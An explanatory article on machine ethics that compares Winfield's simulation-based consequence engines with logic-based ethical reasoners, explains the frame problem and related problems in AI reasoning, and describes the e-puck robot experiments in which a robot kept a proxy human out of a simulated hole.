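# Consequence engines in ethical robots: simulation, deduction and the frame problem

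## What is a consequence engine, and what is it an alternative to?

A consequence engine is the part of a robot's control system that simulates each action the robot could take next and predicts the outcome, so that the robot can discard harmful actions before it moves. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and his colleagues began building robots around such engines in 2014. Their work belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines act within moral limits. Most earlier designs in that field relied on deduction, in which an engineer writes moral rules in a formal logic and the machine derives which actions the rules permit.

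*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) illustrates the difference with a robot and a person near a hole deep enough to injure either of them badly. The person is heading for the hole, and the robot can stand still or move ahead to the left, straight ahead, or ahead to the right.

A robot that works by deduction needs a rule and some facts. The rule might be the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, give the sort of formula this law would need:

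∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Ought(x, ¬p)))

In words, the rule is that for any robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p would injure y, then x ought to see to it that p does not come about. If p is "the person is in the hole", and this would injure her, the obligation follows. To conclude that it should go right, the robot also needs premises about where each of its moves would leave the person, and somebody has to write those down or supply a way of deriving them.

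A robot with a consequence engine runs the four moves in a simulator, one at a time, and records how each ends for both parties. Winfield scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) and supposes these results:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person before she reaches the hole |
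| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

The robot goes right and bumps into the person. It chooses that move using an evaluation rule, which turns predicted outcomes into a ranking or a veto. Here, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule allows every action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it allows the action least dangerous to the person. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, though Winfield's group also tried the scenario with physical robots.

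### Inside the engine

Winfield defines an internal model as a mechanism by which a system represents both itself and its current environment. In a robot, this is a simulator with two parts. The world model represents the walls, holes and moving people nearby, with enough physics to work out collisions. The robot model represents the robot's body, sensors and motors, and a copy of the real robot's controller drives it. Control engineers had long used internal models too, but these typically described the machine alone, using differential equations that treated the environment only as a disturbance.

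The internal model serves as a consequence engine when the robot uses it to answer what-if questions. The controller generates candidate actions, and a tracking system sets the simulator to the current positions and speeds of everything around the robot. In a generate-and-test loop, the simulator runs each action for a fixed time, records the end state, including where each agent moved and what it hit, and resets to the same starting state before running the next. After every action has been simulated, the consequence evaluator applies the evaluation rule and sends the acceptable actions to the controller, which chooses among them according to its task.

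The loop runs beside the main controller, and the robot can operate without it. Winfield bases a safety argument on this. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is only more cautious than necessary, and if it wrongly accepts a dangerous one, the robot behaves as it would have without the engine. Each claim is plausible alone, but the two errors can occur together. The engine may reject the safe action that the controller would have picked and allow a dangerous one, which makes the robot worse off than it would be without the engine. The argument also assumes that the engine only vetoes actions. In the hole scene, the robot leaves its course and collides with someone because of a prediction, so if the prediction is wrong, it has hit a person who was in no danger.

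### Looking ahead without commitment

Winfield credits the basic idea to the computer scientist John Holland, who wrote in 1992 that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of its actions "without actually committing itself" to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built on the same idea in his Tower of Generate and Test, which *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) traces through two of Dennett's books from the mid-1990s. Each storey of the tower holds creatures with a better way of trying things out. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives, so they have to actually make the errors. Popperian creatures test options internally and try only the better ones in the world. Gregorian creatures use social tools, especially language, to benefit from tests that others have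 already done.

Winfield was interested in the tower well before he turned to the robots, and *walterian creatures* (Winfield, 2007) goes through it level by level. On his account, a robot with an internal model is a Popperian creature. The label fits what the robot does, but it doesn't explain how a creature gets an internal model accurate enough to test actions in, which in the robot's case was supplied by a programmer.

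For a later humanoid robot, Winfield and his colleague Dieter Vanderelst also drew on neuroscience. Their paper *An architecture for ethical robots* (2017) uses the simulation theory of cognition, which they take chiefly from Germund Hesslow of Lund University. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (2012), Hesslow proposes that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. His theory rests on three assumptions. First, the brain can activate the motor structures for an action while suppressing its execution. Second, it can activate the sensory cortex from within, much as an outside stimulus would. Third, an action, whether performed or simulated, can call up a simulated perception of its most probable consequences. That perception can prompt another simulated action, so the brain can simulate a whole course of behaviour without any movement.

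The robots follow this theory loosely. Vanderelst and Winfield concede that cognitive science has not worked out how mental simulation is computed, and they designed their simulator by analysing what it had to do. *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?*, a critical review of a related theory about imagined movement, also calls the psychological mechanisms poorly understood. In his lecture slides *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*, Hesslow (2012) lists "internal models of the world" among the notions of a rival school. He dismisses these as homunculus theories, which explain a mind by placing a smaller one inside it. A simulator that extrapolates the paths of two bodies across a floor looks closer to what he rejects than to what he proposes. The theory inspired the engineers, but it is not evidence that the engine predicts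 well.

### Robots that work by proof

A deductive ethical reasoner uses formal logic to derive which actions are permitted from facts and moral rules. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that the first such system to run is generally considered to be the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepts commands from the weapon's planning system. When a command involves lethal force, a first stage gathers evidence about the situation and puts it in logical form. A second stage checks that evidence against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and vetoes any action that would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled.

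In one simulated run, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The evidence stage turns this into statements that the aircraft has identified the target and that the target is close to a cultural landmark. One prohibition covers that combination, so the governor blocks the strike.

If an action passes, the governor searches for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. This system therefore also estimates consequences, but only after checking the rules. Its weak point is the evidence it needs. Arkin's group assumed that a weapon can tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war, and Dennis and Fisher observe that the case studies supplied the necessary information in advance. A later version of the governor monitors conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's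 disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and therefore lose many non-verbal cues. It translates signs such as a raised voice into logical form and selects a spoken intervention or a gesture.

Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute wants robots to perform only actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic, a logic with operators for what an agent ought to do. Engineers select an ethical code and formalise it, then add general truths about time, events and actions, and facts about the particular place, such as the floor plan of a hospital. A theorem prover works from all of this material. If the prover cannot settle a question, the robot suspends its action and people take over the reasoning.

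Their worked example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay a second patient's expensive pain medication to save the hospital money. They consider four candidate ethical codes and check whether each lets them prove that the best outcome will occur, in which life support stays on and the medication is delivered. The proof succeeds only for the code that forbids both harmful actions.

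The example also shows how the two approaches differ. The prover is given the outcome of each combination of actions as a premise. One formula states that if the first robot leaves the life support on and the second delivers the drug, the outcome is the best one. An author has already written in what happens to a patient without a ventilator, so the prover does not work it out. A consequence engine computes such outcomes, within the limits of its simulator.

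Bringsjord and colleagues accept the labour mainly for the sake of trust. A robot that has behaved well in every test may still misbehave in the next case, whereas a proof holds wherever its premises do. They acknowledge that expressive logics are slow to reason in, that the method cannot work where nobody can state an ethical code for the situation, and that standard deontic logic works badly when people break their obligations. Suppose a surgeon ought to operate, ought to tell the patient if he operates, ought not to tell the patient if he doesn't, and then fails to operate. The logic implies both that he ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. In 2006 the group wrote that an approach without logic might succeed but that they could not see one.

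### What kind of ethics, and what kind of agent

Vanderelst and Winfield give their robot consequentialist ethics, on which the rightness of an action depends on its results. They offer two reasons. First, attention to consequences is part of a conception of morality shared by many cultures, which makes it a reasonable starting point. Second, the chief advantage of a simulator is that it can test the outcome of an action without committing to it, which is what a consequentialist needs. Their choice of ethics therefore rests partly on what a simulator can do.

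Winfield also argues in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that consequences can be estimated, but that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. He overstates the difficulty for duty, since Arkin's and Bringsjord's groups had been writing software that reasons about obligations for years. The choice between simulation and deduction also does not correspond to the choice between consequences and duties. Bringsjord's deductive method is neutral among ethical theories, so engineers could use it to formalise a utilitarian code.

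The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes in the same article, cautiously endorsed the robot because almost any plausible moral theory counts consequences as relevant, so a robot that predicts them takes account of one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than that the robot picks the right action all things considered.

How far this makes the robot a moral agent depends on the scale. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes four classes:

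- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm someone, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the available funds before it pays out.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about a variety of situations and determine what to do, including when principles conflict.
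- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

Winfield classes his robot as an explicit agent because it models the consequences of its actions and applies ethical rules to choose between them. In the same article he calls it an "ethical zombie", bound by hard-coded rules and unable to justify what it did. The robot therefore only partly fits the 2017 paper's description of an explicitly ethical robot as one that can both choose and justify its actions. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and Winfield's robot seems to be near the line between them, because it applies a rule as fixed as the cash machine's to situations that vary. Dennis and Fisher classify both Arkin's governor and the consequence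 engines as explicit, so Moor's scale does not separate the two approaches.

### Alternative or addition

Vanderelst and Winfield vary in how strongly they contrast their method with logic-based approaches. In the abstract of their 2017 paper, they set it against existing frameworks for robot ethics and state that it "does not rely on the verification of logic statements". In the discussion, they first present the work as an alternative to the logic-based AI that dominates the field, then speculate that simulation could be "an alternative (or additional) framework". They finally offer it "as an additional method rather than an alternative" because, they say, the field is too young to dismiss any method.

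The statements are compatible if the first describes how the robot reaches a decision and the last describes what engineers should do with the invention. The first applies only to the moment of choice, when the robot simulates actions instead of proving theorems about them. Engineers can still use logic to check the robot, and the paper lists as an advantage of a separate ethical layer that they can formally verify the behaviour it enforces. Vanderelst and Winfield openly adopt Arkin's view that a dedicated component should check a robot's behaviour before execution.

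They do present simulation as more than an additional tool. They write that engineers in other areas of robotics have used it to deal with the limitations of logic-based reasoning. The limitation most relevant to a robot beside a hole is the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying for a reasoner what an action leaves unchanged and which facts matter.

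## What is the frame problem, and why does it trouble robots that deduce what is right?

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, while working out how a computer could use mathematical logic to reason about actions. As Murray Shanahan explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, they asked how to write formulas for the effects of actions without also writing a large number of formulas for everything the actions obviously leave unchanged. Hayes felt that an economical method ought to exist, "yet there doesn't seem to be any other way to do it" (quoted in Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*). Philosophers later gave the same name to the wider problem of how a reasoner finds the facts that matter among all those that don't. Logicians have largely solved the original problem, but the wider one remains, and moral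 decisions make it worse.

### The hole in logical form

McCarthy and Hayes used the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions lead from one situation to the next. A fact that can change between situations is called a *fluent*, and each fluent is written with the situation in which it holds. Do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

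Suppose that in the starting situation, S0, the person stands at the edge of the hole and the hole is open:

AtEdge(Person, S0) ∧ Open(Hole, S0)

To keep things simple, let the robot and the person take turns. The robot can go left, and the person can take another step. An engineer writes an effect axiom for each action:

At(Robot, Left, Do(GoLeft, s))

AtEdge(Person, s) ∧ Open(Hole, s) → InHole(Person, Do(Step, s))

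In words, a robot that goes left ends up on the left, and a person who steps forward from the edge of an open hole falls in.

The robot now has to work out whether going left would leave the person to fall. Anyone can see that it would, but the robot can't prove it. The second axiom applies only if the person is still at the edge and the hole is still open *after* the robot has moved, and neither follows from what the engineer wrote. As far as the logic goes, the robot's move to the left might have closed the hole. The engineer has to add two more formulas:

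AtEdge(Person, s) → AtEdge(Person, Do(GoLeft, s))

Open(Hole, s) → Open(Hole, Do(GoLeft, s))

Logicians call these *frame axioms*. They express what an action leaves alone, and with them the proof goes through.

If missing formulas keep a deductive robot from deriving that the person will fall, the robot also cannot derive from Asimov's law a duty to stop her from falling. A robot of the kind Bringsjord's group wants would then have to wait for people to take over, and she might fall in the meantime.

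Each frame axiom is trivial, but a robot can need a great many. If a robot has 30 actions and 20 fluents, and each action changes 2 fluents and leaves 18 alone, the engineer needs 30 × 18 = 540 frame axioms but only 60 effect axioms, assuming one for each change. Adding a fluent, such as whether the lights are on, could require another 30 formulas. Shanahan notes that M actions and N properties generally need almost MN frame axioms, which are a burden on the designer whether or not the machine stores them.

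Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which concerns writing the axioms, from what he calls the inferential frame problem, which concerns using them. The inferential problem arises because a proof must show that each fact it needs still holds after every intervening action, one action at a time. If the robot makes ten moves before the person takes her step, the proof must apply a frame axiom ten times to show that the hole is still open and ten more times to show that the person is still at its edge.

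### Leaving out what stays the same

STRIPS, a planning program from the early 1970s, avoids frame axioms by keeping a list of current facts. Each action has facts to delete from the list and facts to add. Going left deletes the robot's old position and adds the new one. The program doesn't change the entry for the open hole, so the hole stays open. McCarthy and Hayes had sketched a similar idea in 1969, in which the programmer declares what an action changes and the machine treats everything else as unchanged. Drew McDermott later named this the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie.

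The strategy saves writing and computing, but Thielscher points out that STRIPS works only where the agent can have complete information about the state of the world. A robot near a hole seldom has that information. It may not know whether the person has seen the hole, and a simple list of true facts cannot represent a fact that might be true or false.

Other researchers tried to formalise the same presumption in logic. Shanahan calls it the common sense law of inertia, the assumption that an action leaves a given property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, so it cannot express a law whose exceptions nobody can list in advance. For example, moving an object usually doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. In a non-monotonic logic, a reasoner can draw a conclusion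 by default and withdraw it on learning of an exception.

Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* describes two early proposals. Raymond Reiter's frame default of 1980 is roughly the rule that if the hole was open before the action, and it is consistent to suppose that it is still open afterwards, the reasoner concludes that it is. McCarthy instead introduced a predicate for abnormality. Facts persist through an event unless they are abnormal with respect to it, and the reasoner considers only those models (possible histories that fit the axioms) in which as little as possible is abnormal. Minimising a predicate in this way is called circumscription.

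Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found that McCarthy's method fails on a very small example, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a living person. The axioms include the fact that a loaded gun kills, so the reasoner should conclude that the person dies. That history contains one abnormality, because being alive does not persist through the shot. Another history also fits the axioms and contains just one abnormality: the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, without explanation, and the shot does no harm. Neither abnormality can be removed without introducing the other, so both histories are minimal. The logic supports only conclusions that are true in both, so the reasoner cannot conclude that the person dies. A robot using this logic, with a rule against killing, could not derive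 that firing the gun would break the rule.

Hanks and McDermott were too pessimistic when they concluded that the non-monotonic logics they had considered were inherently incapable of this kind of reasoning. Lifschitz points out that they restated the example in Reiter's logic using a default version of McCarthy's abnormality predicate, and never tested the frame default itself. In 1987, researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog correspond closely to Reiter's defaults. Answer set solvers, programs that search for sets of conclusions consistent with such rules, later made the frame default a practical tool.

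Reiter himself also found a solution within classical logic. It uses *successor-state axioms*, one for each fluent, and Thielscher gives their general form:

F(x, Do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)]

Here γ⁺ covers every way in which an action could make the fluent F true, and γ⁻ covers every way in which an action could make it false. So F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. If the only actions that affect the hole are covering and uncovering it, the axiom is:

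Open(Hole, Do(a, s)) ≡ a = Uncover ∨ [Open(Hole, s) ∧ a ≠ Cover]

If a is GoLeft, it neither covers nor uncovers the hole, so the formula reduces to Open(Hole, Do(GoLeft, s)) ≡ Open(Hole, s). This is the frame axiom, which the robot has now derived, so nobody has to write it by hand. The robot with 30 actions and 20 fluents needs 20 successor-state axioms, plus the assumption that actions with different names are different, instead of 540 frame axioms and 60 effect axioms.

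In Thielscher's example, a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poison. The tea was harmless beforehand, so the milk must have been poisoned. To reconstruct the murder, the reasoner has to establish that she was still alive after he poured the milk. Under the successor-state axiom for being alive, a person dies only by drinking something poisoned. Pouring the milk doesn't meet that condition, so the reasoner can infer that the aunt survived it and died when she drank the tea.

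The axiom depends on its "if and only if", which assumes, as Thielscher makes explicit, that the engineer considers "a fixed, finite set of actions" to be relevant. If the wind blows a board over the hole and the engineer never thought of wind, the robot will deduce, by valid reasoning, that the hole is still open. Successor-state axioms also leave the inferential problem unsolved, because the proof still carries each fact through each situation separately. Thielscher addresses this with the fluent calculus, which represents the whole state of the world as one term. A variable in that term can stand for whatever else may be true, so a single update can carry over all the unaffected facts, including those the robot doesn't know.

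The hole scene has features that the basic situation calculus cannot represent. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list its limitations, among them that it has no durations, no simultaneous actions and no continuous movement. A robot and a person walking towards the same spot need all three. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, replaces the chain of situations with a timeline. Engineers record which events happen when, and which fluents each event initiates or terminates. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, gives this axiom for inertia in the simplest version:

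HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(a, t₁) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

A fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between has terminated ("clipped") it. A similar axiom covers fluents that were true from the start. These axioms stay the same however many actions there are, so the engineer only has to write the actions' effects, which takes 60 formulas in the example.

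Shanahan then uses circumscription twice, on separate parts of the theory. He minimises the effects of actions, so that actions have only the effects the formulas require, and he minimises events, so that only the events in the story happen. This separation deals with the Yale shooting problem. In his version, somebody sneezes between loading the gun and firing it. The reasoner works out what sneezing does before it considers the story, so it cannot conclude that the sneeze unloaded the gun and the victim survived.

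With further additions, the event calculus can represent simultaneous and continuous change. It can represent, for example, that lifting one side of a full soup bowl spills the soup but lifting both sides together raises the bowl without a spill, or that water rises steadily in a vessel until it overflows. An engineer could therefore use it to describe a person's walk towards a hole, though somebody would have to write the formula for her path.

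Shanahan writes in the encyclopedia that the logical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". That seems right, because with these methods an engineer who knows the actions and fluents in advance no longer has to write hundreds of formulas about what stays the same.

### Indirect effects and failed actions

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of an action. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, a spoon resting in the cup comes out too. A robot with the sleeping-dog strategy updates the cup's position but still records the spoon as being in the cupboard. The assumption of inertia makes the error worse, because it allows the robot to conclude by default that the spoon hasn't moved.

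Shanahan works through a standard example in which somebody shoots a turkey while it is walking. The formula for shooting specifies that the turkey dies but not that it stops walking, so by inertia the dead turkey is still walking. Adding a permanent law that whatever is walking is alive produces a contradiction in the event calculus, because the axioms do not allow such a law to end a fluent that the initial description made true. Shanahan instead adds a formula by which any event that ends Alive also ends Walking. For more complicated cases, he uses formulas that trigger new events whenever the conditions for them arise. In one electrical circuit, for example, closing a switch activates a relay, which opens another switch, which keeps a lamp from lighting, all at the same instant.

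In the hole scene, a robot that stops the person by colliding with her may also spill the hot coffee she is carrying. Logic can represent the link between the collision and the spill if somebody has written it down.

The qualification problem concerns the conditions that could stop an action from having its usual effect. McCarthy and Hayes encountered it in an example about a telephone call. If you look up a person's number in the phone book and dial it while he is at home, you will talk to him, unless the page is missing, somebody has inked out the number, the telephone system has failed, or he has suddenly fallen ill. They listed seven such exceptions and noted that one could think of more. They tentatively proposed writing that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, and letting the machine assume that it does unless it has information to the contrary.

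The robot's rescue has the same weakness. Moving right stops the person unless a wheel slips, the battery fails or she steps around the robot. Frame axioms do not help, since they cover what an action leaves unchanged, not whether it succeeds. A default lets the robot act without ruling out each exception, but the robot still has to notice that the floor is wet and infer that its wheels might slip.

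### Dennett's robots and the bomb

That last requirement belongs to the relevance problem. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces this problem with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has in its memory that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it does not deduce that the bomb will come along, and the bomb destroys it.

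The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore.

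R2D1 needs a way to consider the bomb without ever considering the walls. Better frame axioms would not provide this, because even if the robot could derive instantly that the walls keep their colour, it would still have to examine their colour to dismiss it.

Dennett uses a midnight snack to show how much ordinary knowledge a simple task requires. A person making a turkey sandwich and pouring a beer relies on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread the mayonnaise. They also know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that opening the fridge won't cause a nuclear explosion. Nobody stores all this as a list of sentences and reads through it before making a sandwich. Yet they would change their plan at once if they learned that the turkey was poisoned. An intelligent agent has to be sensitive to a huge stock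 of information and still act in time.

Dennett acknowledges that McCarthy and Hayes meant something narrower by "frame problem". He uses the name for the broader difficulty, which Hayes called "the whole pudding", because solving the narrow problem may only move the difficulty elsewhere. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) describes the philosophical objections grouped under the name as "merely superficially related". His complaint about the name is fair. Successor-state axioms answer the 1969 question but don't help R2D1, so it is clearer to give the two problems different names, though a robot still has to find the relevant facts.

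### Fodor's argument that anything may matter

According to Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this task has no natural boundary. Just as evidence from any field may turn out to bear on a scientific hypothesis, Fodor claimed, any fact about a situation could bear on what an action will cause. He called a process *informationally unencapsulated* if there is no limit set in advance on the information that could be relevant to it. He thought the mental processes by which people form beliefs are unencapsulated, and that this is a fundamental barrier to explaining them as computation.

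Which facts are relevant to an action depends on the task, so giving the robot a fixed list for each action is not enough. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf underneath is now bare. An engineer could write rules that link relevant facts to contexts, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it is in. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that this leads to an infinite regress, because recognising a context requires picking out its relevant features, which requires a broader context.

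One response is that computers are fast. A search engine can find every page that contains both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, so searching a large memory need not be slow. Shanahan accepts this but observes that it misses the difficulty, because somebody had to decide to search for those two words.

Another response is that a robot need not find every relevant fact, because people don't either. Novice chess players, for example, often overlook the consequences of a move. Fodor replied that this allows a limit on what the robot considers but doesn't show where to set it. The dissertation *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor's case depends on a standard of rationality that nothing could satisfy. If people don't meet that standard either, that is no reason to think that computation cannot model their minds. This is a good reply to Fodor's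 conclusion about psychology, but it is less help to someone building a robot, who must still choose a limit and answer for what falls outside it.

Fodor also questioned the law of inertia, the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He invented the term *fridgeon* for any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. By turning off the fridge, he changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so the law no longer holds. The example shows that inertia is plausible only for a sensible choice of predicates. It does not revive the representational problem, because logicians can write down the effect in a single short formula.

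In a practical case, an engineer might give the robot a fluent for each object, recording whether it is within two metres of the robot. A single move can then change dozens of facts. The earlier calculation assumed that each action changes 2 of 20 fluents, but that number depends on which 20 the engineer picked.

### Why moral decisions make it harder

The rules of chess determine which facts can affect the value of a move, but there is no such list of the facts that can matter morally. The person approaching the hole may be a firefighter who intends to climb down to a trapped child. She may have brittle bones, so that a collision would hurt her more than most people. She may have told the robot to keep away. Each of these facts could change what the robot ought to do, and an engineer thinking about holes and positions would probably have included none of them.

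In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that the relevance problem's lessons about human thinking favour the claim that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures what is right and wrong. They add that people do not need such a set to become morally competent. They are arguing against *generalists*, who hold that morality rests on general principles. Those who doubt this are called *particularists*.

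If Horgan and Timmons are right, a deductive ethical reasoner has trouble with its rules as well as its facts. Any rule an engineer writes may be wrong to follow in some unforeseen circumstance, which the robot would have to recognise. Non-monotonic logic can represent a duty that holds unless something overrides it, but it does not supply the exceptions. Horgan and Timmons's argument is not conclusive, because exceptionless principles could exist even though people manage without them, and a machine need not reach its moral judgements as people do.

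The relevance problem would remain even if generalism were true. A utilitarian code, for example, has a single principle without exceptions, which is to do whatever produces the most well-being. But under that principle, any fact that affects anyone's well-being is relevant. A ban on injuring people can be just as general, and the robot would still have to find out which of its actions would injure someone, including the person with brittle bones.

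### What a modern deductive reasoner gains

With an answer set solver, an engineer can now express inertia in two short rules for each fluent. Adapted from the rules that Lifschitz gives, those for the hole are:

Open₁ ← Open₀, not ¬Open₁

¬Open₁ ← ¬Open₀, not Open₁

The subscripts stand for the times before and after an action, and "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement after it. So the hole stays open unless the program can derive that it has closed, and it stays closed unless the program can derive that it has opened. Twenty fluents need 40 such rules, however many actions there are. If the engineer adds a 31st action, she only has to write down what it changes, whereas the original scheme would also have required 18 new frame axioms.

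However, the solver reasons only with the facts in its program. Arkin's governor could block the strike on the cemetery only because its designers had given it a way to represent cultural landmarks. If the soldiers had been at a wedding, and the designers had provided no predicate for weddings or civilian guests, no inertia rule would have supplied one. Schubert describes a related limit in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, where he suspects that the ultimate difficulty may be the lack of a uniform strategy for deciding which agents can affect which fluents.

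Adding more facts doesn't remove the difficulty. A robot with 20 fluents can check all of them before the person reaches the hole, but a robot with several million has to choose which to consult, which is the problem R1D1 had. If the engineer keeps the list short, the robot is fast because she decided for it which facts are relevant, before it met the person it is supposed to protect.

That is a reasonable trade-off for some machines. Shanahan observes that engineers who want useful programs, not a reproduction of human intelligence, can set aside the objections of Fodor and Dreyfus. A robot that delivers medicine in one hospital ward may meet few situations its designers did not foresee, but a robot among strangers in a public place will meet more. Its proofs are only as reliable as their premises, so they cannot show how many such situations it will meet.

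## How did a small wheeled robot keep others out of a hole?

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tried the hole scene with physical robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Christian Blum, a visiting doctoral student from the Humboldt University of Berlin, programmed them. Twice a second, a computer loaded the current positions of all the robots into a simulator, and a short rule evaluated the predicted outcomes, so Blum wrote no formulas about what each move leaves unchanged. The rescuer kept a single endangered robot out of the hole every time, but when two were in danger at once, it failed to save either in 14 of 33 runs.

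### The robots and the arena

The robots were e-pucks, each roughly the size of a hockey puck, with two wheels, a small camera and eight short-range infrared sensors. Winfield and Blackmore (2021) point out in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* that an e-puck can interact with objects only by colliding with them. The experimenters called the rescuing robot A, after Asimov. A second e-puck, H, was the proxy human, playing the part of the endangered person.

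The arena measured 220 by 180 cm, and the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A's program contained the hole's position, but H's did not. H drove straight ahead and used its infrared sensors to turn away from anything that came close. A rescued H by getting in its way and triggering this reflex, so the two didn't have to touch. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the score for a "collision" stands for simple obstacle avoidance.

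The rescue therefore depended on H turning away when something blocked its path. A person looking at a phone might trip over the robot, or step around it and carry on towards the hole.

A also had a lot of outside help. A motion-capture system followed reflective markers on top of each robot and gave A its own position and heading and H's. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop connected to the robot by WiFi, as did the consequence engine. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield writes that the simulator is still "logically" inside the robot. That is reasonable for the computing, because a larger robot could carry the laptop. The tracking is a bigger concession, because a robot in a street would have to find people and holes with its own sensors, and any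 mistake would put the simulated person in the wrong place from the start.

The experimenters also programmed the surroundings into the simulator beforehand, so if somebody had closed the hole during a run, A would have kept steering around it.

### One cycle, from tracking to choice

About four seconds into one run with a single proxy human, H, the engine first predicted that H would fall. To make this prediction, the laptop set up the simulator from the tracking data and ran each of A's possible actions in turn for ten simulated seconds, with the simulated H staying on its current course.

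After the engine had scored the outcomes and applied its rule, A drove towards the selected point, adjusting its movement ten times a second. Half a second after the cycle began, the laptop discarded all the predictions and started again from new positions.

The paper explains the scoring with the four moves and danger scores of Winfield's original hole scene:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Total | Does the rule allow it? |
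|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 | No |

The evaluation rule has one branch for when the person is equally safe whatever the robot does and another for when she is not. Her danger scores for the robot's four possible actions differ (10, 10, 4 and 10), so the second branch applies. It allows only the action least dangerous to her, which is going ahead right. A robot that considered only its own safety would have turned left or stood still.

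The second branch ignores the robot's own scores. If the rescue were certain to destroy the robot, raising the robot's score from 4 to 10, the rule would still choose the rescue. In his 2025 account, Winfield also describes the winning move as the one with the lowest combined score. Both descriptions select the same move in the table, where 8 is the lowest total. They would select different moves if the rescue were fatal to the robot, because the rescue would then total 14, compared with 10 for standing still. A robot that minimised the total would let the person fall.

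The first branch also applies when the person will fall whatever the robot does. All four of her scores are then 10, which counts as "equally safe", so the robot looks after itself.

Taken literally, the rule can allow the robot to drive into the hole. Suppose the person stands well clear of the hole, on the robot's right. Moving right would bump into her, for a score of 4, and the other three moves leave her at 0. Her scores differ, so the second branch applies and allows all three of those moves, including the one that takes the robot into the hole. The rule needs a further step that chooses the safest of these for the robot. In the experiments, the engine also penalised any action that took A into the hole. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, who went on to verify the engine formally, report in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) that the robot itself never fell in.

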